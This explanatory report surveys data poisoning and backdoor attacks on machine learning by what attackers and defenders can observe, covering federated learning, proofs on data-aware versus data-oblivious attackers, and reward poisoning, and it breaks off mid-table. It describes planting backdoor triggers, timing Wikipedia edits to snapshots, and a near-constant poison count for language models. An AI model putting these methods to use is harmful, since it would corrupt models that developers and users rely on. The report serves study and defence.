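# How attacker visibility into training state affects data poisoning and backdoor attacks on machine learning

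## What poisoning and backdoor attackers can see, and when

In data poisoning and backdoor attacks, an attacker corrupts a machine learning model during training by tampering with the examples it learns from or with the learning process. The damage appears later, when people use the model. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the first such attacks appeared in 2006, against software that generates signatures for computer worms, and in 2008, against spam filters.

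Attackers in the research literature range from those who know nothing about the training run they are trying to corrupt to those who follow it step by step and adjust their attack. Exactly what the attacker and defender can each see considerably affects how much the extra information helps the attacker and whether the defender can find the injected change in the finished model.

### Training, and three ways to corrupt it

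A model is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, its parameters. Training usually starts from random values and changes them in many small steps. At each step the training program takes a small batch of examples, computes how far the model's answers are from the right ones, and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, write one step as

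θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · ∇ (1/m) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where θₜ is the full set of parameters after t steps. For each of the m examples, the loss L measures the gap between the model's answer f(xᵢ) and the correct label yᵢ. The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which the average loss rises fastest, so the minus sign moves the parameters the other way, and the learning rate η sets the size of the move. At any moment the process has a training state: the current parameters, the running values of the optimiser (the routine that turns gradients into steps), the data or updates received so far, and the rules and settings of the run.

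Data poisoning means corrupting some of the training examples, the pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) in the formula. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a classifier that separates stop signs from speed-limit signs. Planted training examples shift the classifier's boundary, so it mistakes real stop signs for speed-limit signs.

Model poisoning means sending corrupted parameter updates, rather than corrupted examples, into a shared training process. Suppose ten hospitals train one model together and a server averages their proposed changes. For a certain parameter nine of them propose +0.1 and the tenth, which is malicious, proposes −5. The average is −0.41, so one participant has reversed the direction of the step. (NIST uses the term more widely, for any attack in which the adversary controls the model's parameters, including tampering by a supplier.)

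A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen. Hong and colleagues used a small white square as the trigger. They pasted it into the top-left corner of clothing photographs, labelled every such picture "coat", and added these pictures to the training set in a quantity equal to 1% of its size. A model that learns the association will classify a shoe marked with the square as a coat and classify unmarked shoes as before. An attacker can create a backdoor through training examples, model updates or the training code.

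In *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) treated data poisoning as a special case of update poisoning because poisoned examples always result in an altered update. They conjectured that update poisoning is provably stronger, but knew of no formal result showing this.

### One round of federated learning

The hospitals in the example use federated learning, in which clients compute updates on their own data and a server combines the updates into one global model. The clients may be a handful of organisations or many millions of phones. Avent and colleagues describe a typical training round in five steps.

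1. The server selects clients. A phone may qualify only while it is idle, charging and on an unmetered connection.
2. The selected clients download the current parameters and a training program.
3. Each client runs the program on its own data and computes an update, the difference between its new parameters and the ones it downloaded.
4. The server collects the updates and combines them, dropping clients that answer too late.
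5. The server applies the combined update to the global model, and the next round begins.

The method of combination in step 4 is the aggregation rule. The most common one, federated averaging, weights each update by the amount of data behind it. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) gives it as

wᵣ = wᵣ₋₁ + Σᵢ (|Dᵢ| / Σⱼ |Dⱼ|) · Δwᵢ

with wᵣ the global parameters after round r, Δwᵢ the update from client i and |Dᵢ| the size of that client's dataset. A robust rule discards or shrinks unusual updates instead. If the server in the hospital example took the median, it would get +0.1, and the malicious −5 would have no effect.

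In federated learning, a client can see the parameters it downloads, the program it runs, its own data and its own update, but not who else takes part, what they send or how the server combines the updates. The server receives every update in every round and applies the rule for combining them, but it cannot see the clients' data. Many systems further limit what the server can see with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates. This protects the clients' privacy but also prevents the server from checking individual updates for tampering.

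According to Avent and colleagues, federated learning on phones usually runs for 500 to 10,000 rounds, each using 50 to 5,000 devices from a population of a million to ten billion. The production system in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) typically used a few hundred devices at a time and abandoned a round if too few of them reported back.

### Five things an attacker may see

Security researchers usually sort attackers into white-box (full knowledge of the system), black-box (little or none) and gray-box (anything between), but these labels are coarse. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) points out that one paper's black-box attacker knew every feature the victim's model used, while another's had only the raw data. Asking about five kinds of information separately is more useful, since an attacker may have any of them without the rest.

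A data-aware attacker, which some papers call "sample-adaptive", sees the training examples before corrupting them. A data-oblivious attacker knows the distribution the examples come from, but not the examples themselves. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes an early attack on spam filters that came in both versions. The attacker planted ordinary words in messages that the filter would learn as spam, so that it would later block legitimate mail. An attacker with a sample of the victim's real correspondence could match its vocabulary, while one without a sample used a dictionary of words common in legitimate mail or in spam.

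Avent and colleagues distinguish attackers who see the model's current parameters, attackers who never do, and "stale whitebox" attackers, who have a copy from an earlier round. Partial visibility is also common outside federated learning. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes an attacker who has the pre-trained model that a victim starts from but not the data the victim will use to fine-tune it. An attacker without the parameters can train a surrogate model, prepare the attack on it, and hope the attack also works on the victim's model. Cinà and colleagues found that most black-box poisoning attacks up to 2022 worked this way.

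Other participants' updates matter only in shared training. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) observes that a client who knew what all the others were about to send could cancel their updates and replace the global model with one of its own choosing. That requires a lot of advance knowledge, but the same survey adds that clients' updates differ less from one round to the next as the model converges, so old information about them stays useful for longer. *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (2018) shows that a client can get some of this information by subtracting one global model from the next, which gives the weighted sum of all the participants' changes. The client learns this sum only after the round is over and cannot separate the individual contributions.

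The server's rules and settings include the aggregation rule, any limit on the size of an update and any filter for suspicious updates. An attacker who knows the filter can craft updates that just pass it. Many papers assume the attacker has this knowledge, although *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022) calls it unrealistic for a client to know how the server aggregates updates.

Finally, an attacker may see signs of whether its contribution took effect. A client who joins a later round can test the new global model for the behaviour it tried to plant, and someone who can only query a deployed model can run a rougher version of the same test. Without such feedback, the attacker has to rely on its own forecast. Suciu and colleagues warn that attackers tend to overestimate the damage, because the poison may exploit gaps in the attacker's partial copy of the data that do not exist in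 the victim's.

### Visibility is not power, and neither is timing

Suciu and colleagues distinguish what an attacker can read from what it can write. In their example, a malware author who gets a program into a malware detector's training set has chosen every byte of the program, but the detector's engineers decide whether to label it malicious or harmless. NIST also separates knowledge from capabilities. Under capabilities, it lists control of the training data, model, test inputs and source code, query access to the model, and any limit on the attacker's control of labels. It also notes that read access to data or parameters may be crucial for a stronger attack even when the attacker can modify neither.

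Attacks also differ in timing. Hong and colleagues consider poison that enters at the start of training and poison that enters when the owner updates an already trained model. A static attacker fixes all corruptions before training starts, while an adaptive attacker chooses each one during training, after observing some of the training state. Adaptivity therefore requires both a view of the training state and repeated access. Someone who has read the entire dataset but can plant examples only once, in advance, is data-aware but still static. Avent and colleagues make a similar point about federated clients, whose ability to adapt matters little unless they take part more than once.

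"Adaptive" has a second meaning in the security literature, which causes some confusion. NIST and many authors use it for attacks designed with knowledge of the defence. In the terms above, that knowledge is visibility of the rules, which a static attacker can also have.

### Four situations

| Situation | What the attacker sees | What it can change | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text scraped from the web | Public pages, sometimes the list of sources or the collection schedule | Pages it controls or can edit | Before training |
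| Model updated on user feedback | The model's answers, before and after updates | Its own submissions | Repeatedly |
| Federated learning client | Parameters in the rounds it joins; others' updates at most as a sum | Its own data and update | Once or a few times among millions of phones; every round among a few organisations |
| Contractor who trains the model | Everything | Everything, including the code | Until delivery |

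An attacker who poisons web data sees nothing of the training state but can sometimes predict when the data will be copied. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) assumes an adversary who knows only what dataset publishers make public. For image collections, that was a list of web addresses, some of which had expired and were for sale. By the paper's estimate, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two large datasets. The paper also examines Wikipedia, a standard source of training text. Wikipedia's editors revert vandalism within minutes on average, but the snapshot procedure visited articles in a documented order, so an outsider could predict to the minute when a given page would be copied and time an edit accordingly.

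An attacker may not need to see much of the training process to plant a backdoor. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of poisoned documents needed stayed roughly the same across language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens (word fragments). If this holds for larger models, an attacker can plan without knowing how big the dataset is.

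A user whose messages are used to train a model cannot see its parameters, but can watch how it responds and try again. Cinà and colleagues count Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a real case of poisoning. Tay was designed to learn language from its users and picked up offensive statements from them.

Goldblum and colleagues describe a federated client as having complete control of its own data, labels and updates but seeing only a small part of the whole. How often it can act depends on the setting. One phone among hundreds of millions will probably take part at most once, whereas a hospital in a group of ten would normally take part in every round. An attacker who controls a large pool of phones gets a recent copy of the parameters in almost every round, much like the hospital.

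The contractor can observe training directly because it runs the training on data the customer supplies. It can alter the examples, the code or, as NIST mentions, the random number generator. The main constraint is the customer's acceptance test, which requires the model to score well on data the customer kept back. Crude sabotage would fail this test, but a backdoor can pass if the test data do not contain its trigger.

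### What the defender sees

Defenders, like attackers, differ in what they can see and control. Cinà and colleagues list four things a defender may have: the training data (including the poison), a separate clean dataset for validation, control of the training procedure, and the model's parameters. Saved checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters made during training, also belong on the list because they let a defender check when a behaviour first appeared.

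A customer who hires a contractor to train a model may have only the finished model and some clean data, or may only be able to query the model. A company that trains on scraped text can keep the data, updates and checkpoints, though no one can read all of the billions of documents. A federated learning server has the global model's history but no training data, and secure aggregation also prevents it from seeing individual updates.

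Whether a defender can detect an attack can depend on whether they observe training or only the finished model. Hong and colleagues measured gradients during training and found that poisoned examples produced larger gradients than clean ones, a difference visible only to someone who observes the updates. A defender who has only the finished model may face an undetectable backdoor, meaning that no efficient test with a specified level of access can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

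### What proofs, experiments and field evidence can show

A proof can show exactly how much visibility helps an attacker. It defines two attackers who differ in one piece of information and bounds the damage each can do by any method. The bound holds for the learning problem in the theorem, which real training may not resemble. Avent and colleagues say the guarantees of robust aggregation rules may depend on assumptions that are often not met, and NIST notes that widely used learning algorithms have no information-theoretic security proofs.

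Experiments test particular attacks on real networks. The informative ones hold everything fixed except what the attacker can see. If an attack succeeds, the attacker had enough information for that attack on that model, but a failure may only mean that nobody has found a better attack yet. White-box experiments are useful for testing defences against a worst case, but Suciu and colleagues object that overstating the attacker's abilities gives an inaccurate picture of the threat to real systems. Federated learning experiments are also limited because most researchers don't have a fleet of phones and have to simulate one.

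Only field evidence bears directly on what real attackers could see and did, and therefore on which threat models are realistic for production. There is little of it, and it comes from uncontrolled conditions. Tay's users, for example, got feedback from the model, but there was no version of Tay without that feedback for comparison. Field evidence also overrepresents attacks that somebody noticed, and victims have little reason to look for a backdoor that works as intended.

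## Proofs on what it is worth to see the training data

Two proofs compare data-aware attackers, who have read the training examples, with data-oblivious ones, who know only the distribution. Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020), in *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*, proved that hiding the training data can protect a learner almost completely. Blanc and Valiant (2026), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved that the data-aware attacker loses its advantage if the learner collects more data and trains on a random part of it. The two results are compatible because they differ in what they let the defender change.

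### Two games that differ in one move

Deng and colleagues use a security game, a format from cryptography that specifies what the attacker knows, when it acts and what counts as a win. The learner's task in their game is feature selection, or identifying which of many measured quantities affect an outcome. For example, a hospital might have thousands of gene readings per patient and want to know which ones influence the severity of a disease. The attacker wants the algorithm to select the wrong features. Deng and colleagues imagine a drug company that would profit if an irrelevant factor seemed to matter.

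The data-oblivious game has four steps.

1. The attacker, who knows the selection algorithm and the distribution the data come from, submits k poisoned examples.
2. The challenger, who plays the honest side, draws n clean examples from the distribution.
3. The challenger runs the algorithm on the clean examples alone, then on the clean and poisoned examples together.
4. The attacker wins if the two runs select different features.

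The data-aware game swaps the first two steps. The challenger draws the clean examples and shows them to the attacker, who then submits the k poisoned ones. Both games limit the size of the numbers in each poisoned example, since one enormous example could otherwise outweigh the whole dataset. Everything else is also the same, so any difference in the chance of winning comes from having seen the clean examples.

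### Why LASSO separates the two attackers

Deng and colleagues play these games against LASSO, a standard form of linear regression for problems with many features of which only a few are relevant. LASSO chooses the weights θ that minimise

(1/n) · ‖Y − Xθ‖² + (2λ/n) · ‖θ‖₁

where X has one row per patient and one column per feature, and Y lists the outcomes. The first term is the squared prediction error. The second is a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, and λ sets its strength. Because of the penalty, a feature's weight stays at exactly zero unless the feature helps enough with prediction. More precisely, LASSO leaves feature j out as long as

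| Σᵢ Xᵢⱼ · (Yᵢ − Ŷᵢ) | < λ

where Ŷᵢ is the model's prediction for patient i. The sum measures how closely the feature tracks whatever the model has failed to explain.

For an irrelevant feature, this sum is usually small, but among thousands of features a few will come close to λ by chance. Deng and colleagues call these features "unstable". One poisoned example can raise the sum by about 1. Suppose λ is 50, a typical irrelevant feature has a sum of 10, and an unstable one has a sum of 45. An attacker would need about 40 poisoned examples to get the typical feature selected, but only about five for the unstable one.

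A data-aware attacker can compute all the sums and attack the unstable feature directly. A data-oblivious attacker may be sure that an unstable feature exists, but every irrelevant feature has the same distribution, so it can only guess which one is unstable. Attacking all the features at once also fails, because the size limit on each poisoned example makes the value it can place on each feature too small.

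Deng and colleagues prove that, in some problems, seeing the data can raise an attacker's chance of success from near zero to near certainty. For any budget k and any two probabilities ε₁ < ε₂ between 0 and 1, say 1% and 99%, there is a LASSO problem with normally distributed data in which no data-oblivious attacker wins with probability above ε₁, while some data-aware attacker wins with probability at least ε₂. The proof adds irrelevant features until at least one of them is almost certain to be unstable. The theorem doesn't establish how large the advantage is on an ordinary dataset, which the paper's experiments address.

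### How much of the data an attacker has to see

In their experiments, Deng and colleagues measured how many poisoned examples an attacker needs on average to get an irrelevant feature selected. All the attackers planted the same kind of example and differed only in how they chose the feature. The researchers showed the attackers a random share of the data, from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points.

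On artificial data with 300 rows and 500,000 features, an attacker who saw none of the data needed far more poisoned examples than one who saw all of it. Results were similar on two medical datasets, one with 187 smokers and 19,993 genes and the other with 171 patients and 5,748 genes. Even an attacker with half of the medical data could not identify the most unstable feature. In some of the experiments, knowing 20% of the data was hardly better than knowing none of it, probably because instability depends on the particular full sample and a fifth of the rows reveals little about it. A smaller share of the data was enough to help the attacker on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each pixel is a feature. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's lower noise.

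The comparison on real data may somewhat overstate how much secrecy helps. An attacker who sees 0% of the artificial data picks a feature at random, which is the best it can do when all irrelevant features are alike. In real data, genes differ from one another, as do pixels, so an attacker who knew their general distribution, as the theorem assumes, could probably do better than a random guess.

Deng and colleagues also compare the two attackers in classification, where the attacker wants the model to make more mistakes. The data are points on a plane, a straight line through the centre separates the two classes, and the learner picks the line with the fewest errors on its training set. If the attacker may add poisoned points equal to a fraction ε of the sample, the data-aware attacker can cause an error rate proportional to ε, while the data-oblivious attacker can cause one proportional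 to ε² at most. With ε = 0.1 and constants ignored, these rates are 10% and 1%. The data-aware attacker finds the true boundary and puts mislabelled points where they make a tilted line fit the training set better. The data-oblivious attacker does not know where the boundary is, so few of its points land close enough to it to affect which line the learner picks.

The paper only sketches this proof. The gap arises partly because the data-oblivious attacker has not seen the sample, and partly because it does not know which boundary applies, since the theorem averages over all possible boundaries. In the LASSO game, by contrast, it knew the whole distribution. An attacker who knew the boundary but had never seen the sample would presumably do much better than ε². In a simulation with 1,000 points and budgets of up to 20%, the data-aware attack raised the error steadily with ε, while three data-oblivious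 strategies, all based on random points, had no consistent effect.

The gap between data-aware and data-oblivious attackers is even wider when they can only delete examples. Deleting at random leaves the learner with a smaller but otherwise normal sample, so a data-oblivious attacker achieves almost nothing when the dataset is large. A data-aware attacker can remove exactly the points that mark the decision boundary.

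Deng and colleagues conclude that keeping the training sample secret can serve as a defence. They compare the hidden sample to a secret key in cryptography, because the attacker may know the algorithm and the distribution and lack only the outcome of a random draw. As an example, they describe data owners who train a model together under a cryptographic protocol that shows each owner only its own records.

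### Subsampling removes the advantage

The LASSO theorem assumes a fixed algorithm and a fixed amount of data. In a paper first released in 2024 and revised in October 2026, Blanc and Valiant let the defender change both. Their "adaptive" attacker sees the whole sample and then corrupts it once, so in this report's terms it is data-aware but static.

Blanc and Valiant defend an algorithm that needs n examples by collecting a larger pool of m, drawing n of them at random, and running the algorithm on those. The data-aware attacker may read the entire pool and corrupt its permitted share, but it does not know which examples the defender will draw. The data-oblivious attacker has to decide how to alter the distribution before anyone draws any examples from it. Blanc and Valiant prove that, with a large enough pool, the data-aware attacker can do almost exactly as much against the subsampled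 algorithm as the data-oblivious attacker can against the original. This holds for every algorithm and for all the usual kinds of corruption, including adding, deleting, replacing and relabelling examples.

Subsampling works because the data-aware attacker's advantage came from chance quirks of the particular sample, like the unstable feature in LASSO. The attacker can still find the quirks of the pool, but a small random draw from the pool has its own, which arise only after the attacker has acted. The attacker still controls the general make-up of the pool, but a data-oblivious attacker can control that too.

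An example from the paper shows why the proof takes some care. The data are fair coin flips, zeros and ones, and the attacker may change half of them. A data-aware attacker can look at the pool and change whichever value is less common, which leaves all zeros or all ones, so two examples drawn from the pool always match. No single data-oblivious strategy has this effect, because its draws are independent and cannot be all zeros in some runs and all ones in others. But a data-oblivious attacker could get the same result by tossing a coin first and then committing to "all zeros" or "all ones". Blanc and Valiant show that, after subsampling, any data-aware attack comes within a small error of such a random mixture of data-oblivious attacks. A mixture cannot outperform the best attack in it, so the data-aware attacker gains almost nothing.

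To find the mixture, the proof splits the corrupted pools into cases according to the values of a few randomly chosen examples. Within each case, a small sample from the rest of the pool behaves almost as if its examples were drawn independently. This result is called the pinning lemma, and researchers in statistical physics and computer science discovered it separately. If the split is too fine, individual cases may no longer resemble anything a data-oblivious attacker could produce within its budget. A larger pool lets the proof fix enough examples to get near-independence without splitting too finely.

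Blanc, Lange, Malik and Tan had conjectured the equivalence in 2022 and proved it for attackers who only add examples and, separately, for algorithms that use the data only through approximate averages. Additions are easier to handle because the attacker has the same options whatever the clean sample contains, whereas the effect of deleting an example depends on what that example is.

### The price in examples

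The pool has to be very large. According to Blanc and Valiant's theorem, it is enough to have

m = O( n⁴ (ln d)² / ε⁴ )

The symbols have the following meanings.

- m is the number of examples in the pool.
- n is the number of examples the algorithm trains on.
- d is the largest number of values the attacker can give a single example, counting the original value. It equals 2 if the attacker can only keep or delete an example, or keep or flip a yes/no label.
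- ε is the error allowed in the equivalence. For any test of the algorithm's output, the two attackers' best chances of passing it differ by at most ε.
- O( ) means "up to a constant factor", which the theorem does not specify.

If n = 1,000, d = 2 and ε = 0.1, then n⁴ is 10¹², (ln 2)² is about 0.48 and 1/ε⁴ is 10⁴, so m is about 5 × 10¹⁵. The defender would collect about five quadrillion examples and train on a thousand of them. Even for an algorithm that needs only ten examples, the formula gives about 48 million with the same d and ε.

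The proof requires pools this large, but a much smaller pool may work in practice. Blanc and Valiant suggest that practitioners who cannot tell which sort of attacker they face should try subsampling anyway. At realistic pool sizes, however, the intuition behind the theorem supports this advice more than the theorem itself does.

Other results show that some extra data is unavoidable against a data-aware attacker. In Gaussian mean testing, the task is to decide from samples whether a bell-shaped distribution is centred on zero. Blanc and Valiant cite a 2023 proof by Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues that, for suitable versions of this problem, n examples are enough when a data-oblivious attacker adds poison, but about n^(4/3) are needed when a data-aware attacker does. For n = 1,000, that is about 10,000 examples.

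Blanc and Valiant add a simpler case with a larger gap. A learner wants to estimate how many different values a source can produce when all are equally likely. The efficient method is to watch for repeats, which start to appear after about √N draws from N possible values, as in the birthday problem. An attacker who removes half of the distribution before the sample is drawn cannot prevent repeats among the remaining values, but one who sees the sample can delete the duplicates, and the learner then needs about N examples. For a source with a million values, the requirement rises from roughly a thousand examples to roughly a million.

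The attacker here only deletes examples, so d is 2 and the result can be compared directly with the worked example above. An algorithm that needs 1,000 examples against the data-oblivious attacker may need about a million against the data-aware one, and five quadrillion are always enough, up to constants and logarithmic factors. In general, if an algorithm needs n examples against the data-oblivious attacker, the number needed to neutralise a data-aware attacker who deletes examples is between n² and n⁴.

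*On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) constructs a family of distributions that a learner can identify even if a data-oblivious attacker adds examples, but not if a data-aware attacker does. Against the data-aware attacker, no sample size lets a learner keep its error within a fixed multiple of the poisoned share. Each distribution occasionally produces a special example that reveals which distribution it is, and the learner waits for one to appear. These examples are so rare that an attacker who sees the sample can delete them all within its budget. The paper then converts this deletion attack into one that only adds examples. The adding attacker makes two samples look the same by inserting into each the examples it lacks from the other, rather than removing the examples that distinguish them.

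This is compatible with Blanc and Valiant's theorem because the family has infinitely many possible values, so d is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Lechner and colleagues call their problem somewhat contrived, but it proves that any general equivalence for attackers who add examples must depend in some way on the size of the domain.

### Why both theorems hold

Deng and colleagues ask how often each attacker beats a particular algorithm on n examples. Blanc and Valiant ask whether a defender facing a data-aware attacker can regain the safety of the data-oblivious case by collecting more data and subsampling it. A learner that attackers often beat on n examples may still be able to regain that safety in this way.

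Whether hiding the training data helps in practice depends on how much data the defender can get. Deng and colleagues' artificial experiment had 300 rows and 500,000 features. If each number takes up 32 bits and the attacker may add any rows it likes, ln d is about 11 million, and with ε = 0.1 the bound on the pool is around 10²⁸ rows. The study of 187 smokers could not have come close to that size. For datasets like these, with few examples and many features, keeping the records secret does protect against this attack. Blanc and Valiant interpret their theorem as showing that private data is not much more robust than public data, but their "not much" allows up to a polynomial increase in the sample, which can be far more data than exists.

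Both theorems concern attackers who see the training data but not the model during training. For LASSO this restriction hardly matters, because anyone with the data and the algorithm can compute the model. Neural networks, however, start from random parameters and process their examples in random order, so an attacker who has the whole training set still does not know the parameters at a given step. The theorems therefore do not establish how much an attacker would gain by observing those parameters.

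### Attackers who see only past examples

An attacker who watches the examples arrive falls between one who sees the whole dataset and one who sees none of it. This attacker knows every example that has arrived so far but none of the later ones, and is adaptive in the sense used here.

*Learning under p-Tampering Attacks* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2017) studies a restrained version of the attack. The attacker gains control of each incoming example independently with probability p, and may replace it with any other correctly labeled example. Because the labels are correct, no single replacement can be shown to be false, and the attacker can always claim that its examples came from the same source as the rest.

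Their main bound applies to any quantity f between 0 and 1 that depends on the training data S. If μ is the average of f without an attack, the attacker can raise that average by at least

p · Var[f(S)] / (1 − p + pμ)

which is never less than p · Var[f(S)]. Var is the variance, a measure of how much f changes from one random training set to another. To use this against a learner, let f be 1 when the finished model misclassifies a chosen input and 0 otherwise, so that μ is the probability of a mistake and the variance is μ(1 − μ). If the learner gets the input wrong in 20% of training runs, an attacker who controls a tenth of the examples can raise this to at least 21.7%, and one who controls half of them to at least 33%. The attacker estimates how likely a mistake would be if the remaining examples all arrived untouched, and uses these estimates to choose its replacements.

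The guaranteed damage is modest, but it applies to every learning algorithm, and the attacker doesn't need false labels or knowledge of future training examples. A learner avoids this damage only if its answer on the chosen input never varies with the training sample. The guarantee is close to the best possible of its kind, since no larger fixed multiple of p · Var[f(S)] holds for every f. The damage to particular algorithms may be greater.

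Making a model worse in general is harder than making it fail on a particular input. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that if some rule available to the learner fits the clean data perfectly, p-tampering cannot stop the learner from finding a good rule, for any constant p below 1. The result depends on the attacker being restricted to correct labels. In a yes/no problem, an attacker who could assign labels at random to about half of the examples would make the data useless.

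A small increase in visibility can undo this protection. Mahloujifar and colleagues consider an attacker who can replace at most a fraction p of all the examples and chooses which ones. Learning is still possible if the attacker must decide before seeing each example, but it fails on some problems if the attacker can look first, even though every label is still correct. The attacker can replace only the examples that would let the learner tell two competing rules apart. Lechner and colleagues' attacker succeeds in much the same way when it removes the rare revealing examples.

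The p-tampering model also fits a dataset that several parties build together. If ten organisations contribute equally and their examples arrive in random order, each supplies about a tenth of the data at any stage. One malicious organisation that can see what the others have already sent is then a p-tampering attacker with p of about 0.1. Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed later studied poisoning when several parties share the training in *Universal Multi-party Poisoning Attacks* (2019).

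It is less clear how much of the data-aware attacker's advantage comes from seeing past examples alone. The LASSO theorem of Deng and colleagues implies that an attacker who sees past examples is stronger than one who sees none, or that an attacker who sees everything is stronger than one who sees only the past, or both, but they do not determine which. Blanc and Valiant prove that subsampling removes both differences for attackers who add examples. If the pool being sampled is large enough, attackers who know all of the examples, only the earlier ones or none of them have the same chance of success to within ε, even if false labels are allowed.

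## Proofs on what it is worth to see the model as it learns

An attacker who can follow a model's parameters during training gains a lot in some learning problems and very little in others. The known gain is large in a reinforcement learning task where what the model has learned so far determines which data it gets next. The gain is small for a running average, where reading the current value increases the damage by at most about a quarter. For some simple learners, researchers have proved upper limits on the damage any attacker can do, however closely it follows the training. They have not proved that an attacker who cannot see the model must be slow or weak.

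### Poisoning as a control problem

Control theory studies how to steer a changing system by acting on it repeatedly. It describes the system by its state, the actions available to the controller, and the dynamics, which are the rule that produces the next state from the current state and the action. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, apply this description to a model that learns from a stream of examples. The state is the model's current parameters θₜ, together with the clean example zₜ that has just arrived. The action is the poisoned example aₜ that the attacker puts in its place. The dynamics are the learner's update rule,

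θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, aₜ)

which could be one step of gradient descent. At each step the attacker pays a cost

gₜ = λ · N(θₜ) + C(zₜ, aₜ)

where N measures how far the model is from what the attacker wants, C measures how much the attacker changed the example, and λ sets the balance between them. To plant a backdoor, the attacker can let N be the model's loss on a special input that it wants the model to treat in a certain way. The attacker tries to minimise the expected total of γᵗ · gₜ over all steps, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and gives later steps less weight.

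A solution to this problem is a policy, which assigns an action to every state the attacker might face. An adaptive attacker can follow any policy, while a static attacker is limited to a fixed sequence of actions. As with LASSO, watching the model adds nothing if the attacker already knows enough to compute every later state. It becomes useful when the attacker doesn't know the data beforehand or the learner makes random choices.

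### What it costs not to know the future

The attacker in Zhang, Zhu and Lessard's problem knows the update rule, the starting parameters and every example that has arrived so far, so it can work out the current model without observing it directly. It does not know the future examples or the distribution P they come from.

It can estimate P from the examples it has seen, plan a series of actions as if the estimate were correct, carry out only the first action, and plan again when the next example arrives. Engineers call this model predictive control. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard prove a bound on what the attacker loses by relying on an estimate. Let d be the total difference between the estimated and true probabilities, summed over all possible examples, and let M be the highest possible cost of a single step. The policy that is best for the estimate then costs at most

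γ · M · d / (1 − γ)²

more than the policy that is best for the true distribution. If the stream draws from a finite set of examples, d shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n observations, so the loss disappears as the attacker keeps watching.

The bound is loose at realistic sample sizes. With γ = 0.99, the value in the paper's experiments, it equals 9,900 · M · d. No policy can have a total cost above 100 · M, so the bound is uninformative until d falls to about 0.01. Getting d that low takes about 14 million observations for a set of 1,000 distinct examples at 95% confidence, according to the paper's finite-sample formula.

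Much less data was enough in the experiments. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard compared their attackers with a "clairvoyant" one that knew the whole stream in advance. In a small test, a learner tracked the centres of two clusters, whose true positions were −1 and +1. Its estimates started at −2 and +2, and the attacker wanted to push them to −3 and +3. The costs after 500 steps were as follows.

| Attacker | Total cost |
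|---|---|
| No attack | 3,643 |
| Greedy, minimises the cost of the current step | 3,372 |
| Plans ahead, recalculating at every step | 1,265 |
| Plans ahead, using a policy learned once at the start | 1,267 |
| Clairvoyant | 1,256 |

Not knowing the future made the planning attackers' results less than 1% worse. They made large changes to the first examples and then needed only small changes to hold the centres in place. The greedy attacker had the same view of the model but never made the large early changes.

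The pattern was similar on ten streams drawn from real datasets, where the planning attackers had 1,000 examples from before the attack. The attacker that recalculated at every step matched the clairvoyant one on all seven streams where it could plan 80 steps ahead. It did worse on the other three, where limited computing time let it plan only 20 steps ahead. The greedy attacker did little better than no attack on any of the streams.

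Because the update rule in these tests had no randomness, the clairvoyant attacker was in effect a static attacker that knew all the data and their order. The adaptive attackers did nearly as well, so seeing the data as they arrived was almost as good as knowing them in advance. But every attacker could alter every example and compute the current model, so the tests do not measure how much an attacker would lose if it could not work out the parameters.

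### Poisoning an agent's rewards

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) compares attacks that use the model's current state with attacks that ignore it. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and learns from the rewards it receives. When users provide the rewards, through clicks or expressions of approval, a malicious user can falsify them.

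The agent in their analysis uses Q-learning. It keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a, which estimates the total future reward from taking that action in that state. When the agent takes action a, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it updates the entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · ( r + δ + γ · max Q(s′, a′) )

Here α is the learning rate, γ sets how much later rewards count, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. The attacker can add any δ between −Δ and +Δ to the reward. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, but with a small probability ε, the exploration rate, it picks an action at random.

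The running example is a chain of five states in which the agent can move left or right and the goal is at the right end. Each move gives a reward of −0.1 and reaching the goal gives 1, so the best policy is always to go right. The attacker wants the agent to go right everywhere except in the leftmost state, where it should move left into the wall. The agent starts next to the goal and gains little by visiting the leftmost state. Zhang, Ma and colleagues measure an attack by the expected number of steps during which the Q-table does not yet produce the attacker's policy.

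### How large the reward changes must be

If the attacker changes every reward by Δ, the effect on a table entry adds up to Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + …, or Δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the attacker can shift an entry by at most 10Δ in the long run. The attacker can raise one action's entry and lower another's, so it can reverse a preference only if the two entries differ by at most 20Δ. In the leftmost state of the chain, going right is worth about 0.139 more than going left, so the attacker needs Δ to be at least 0.0069.

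Zhang, Ma and colleagues define four thresholds for Δ.

| Threshold | In the chain | What it means |
|---|---|---|
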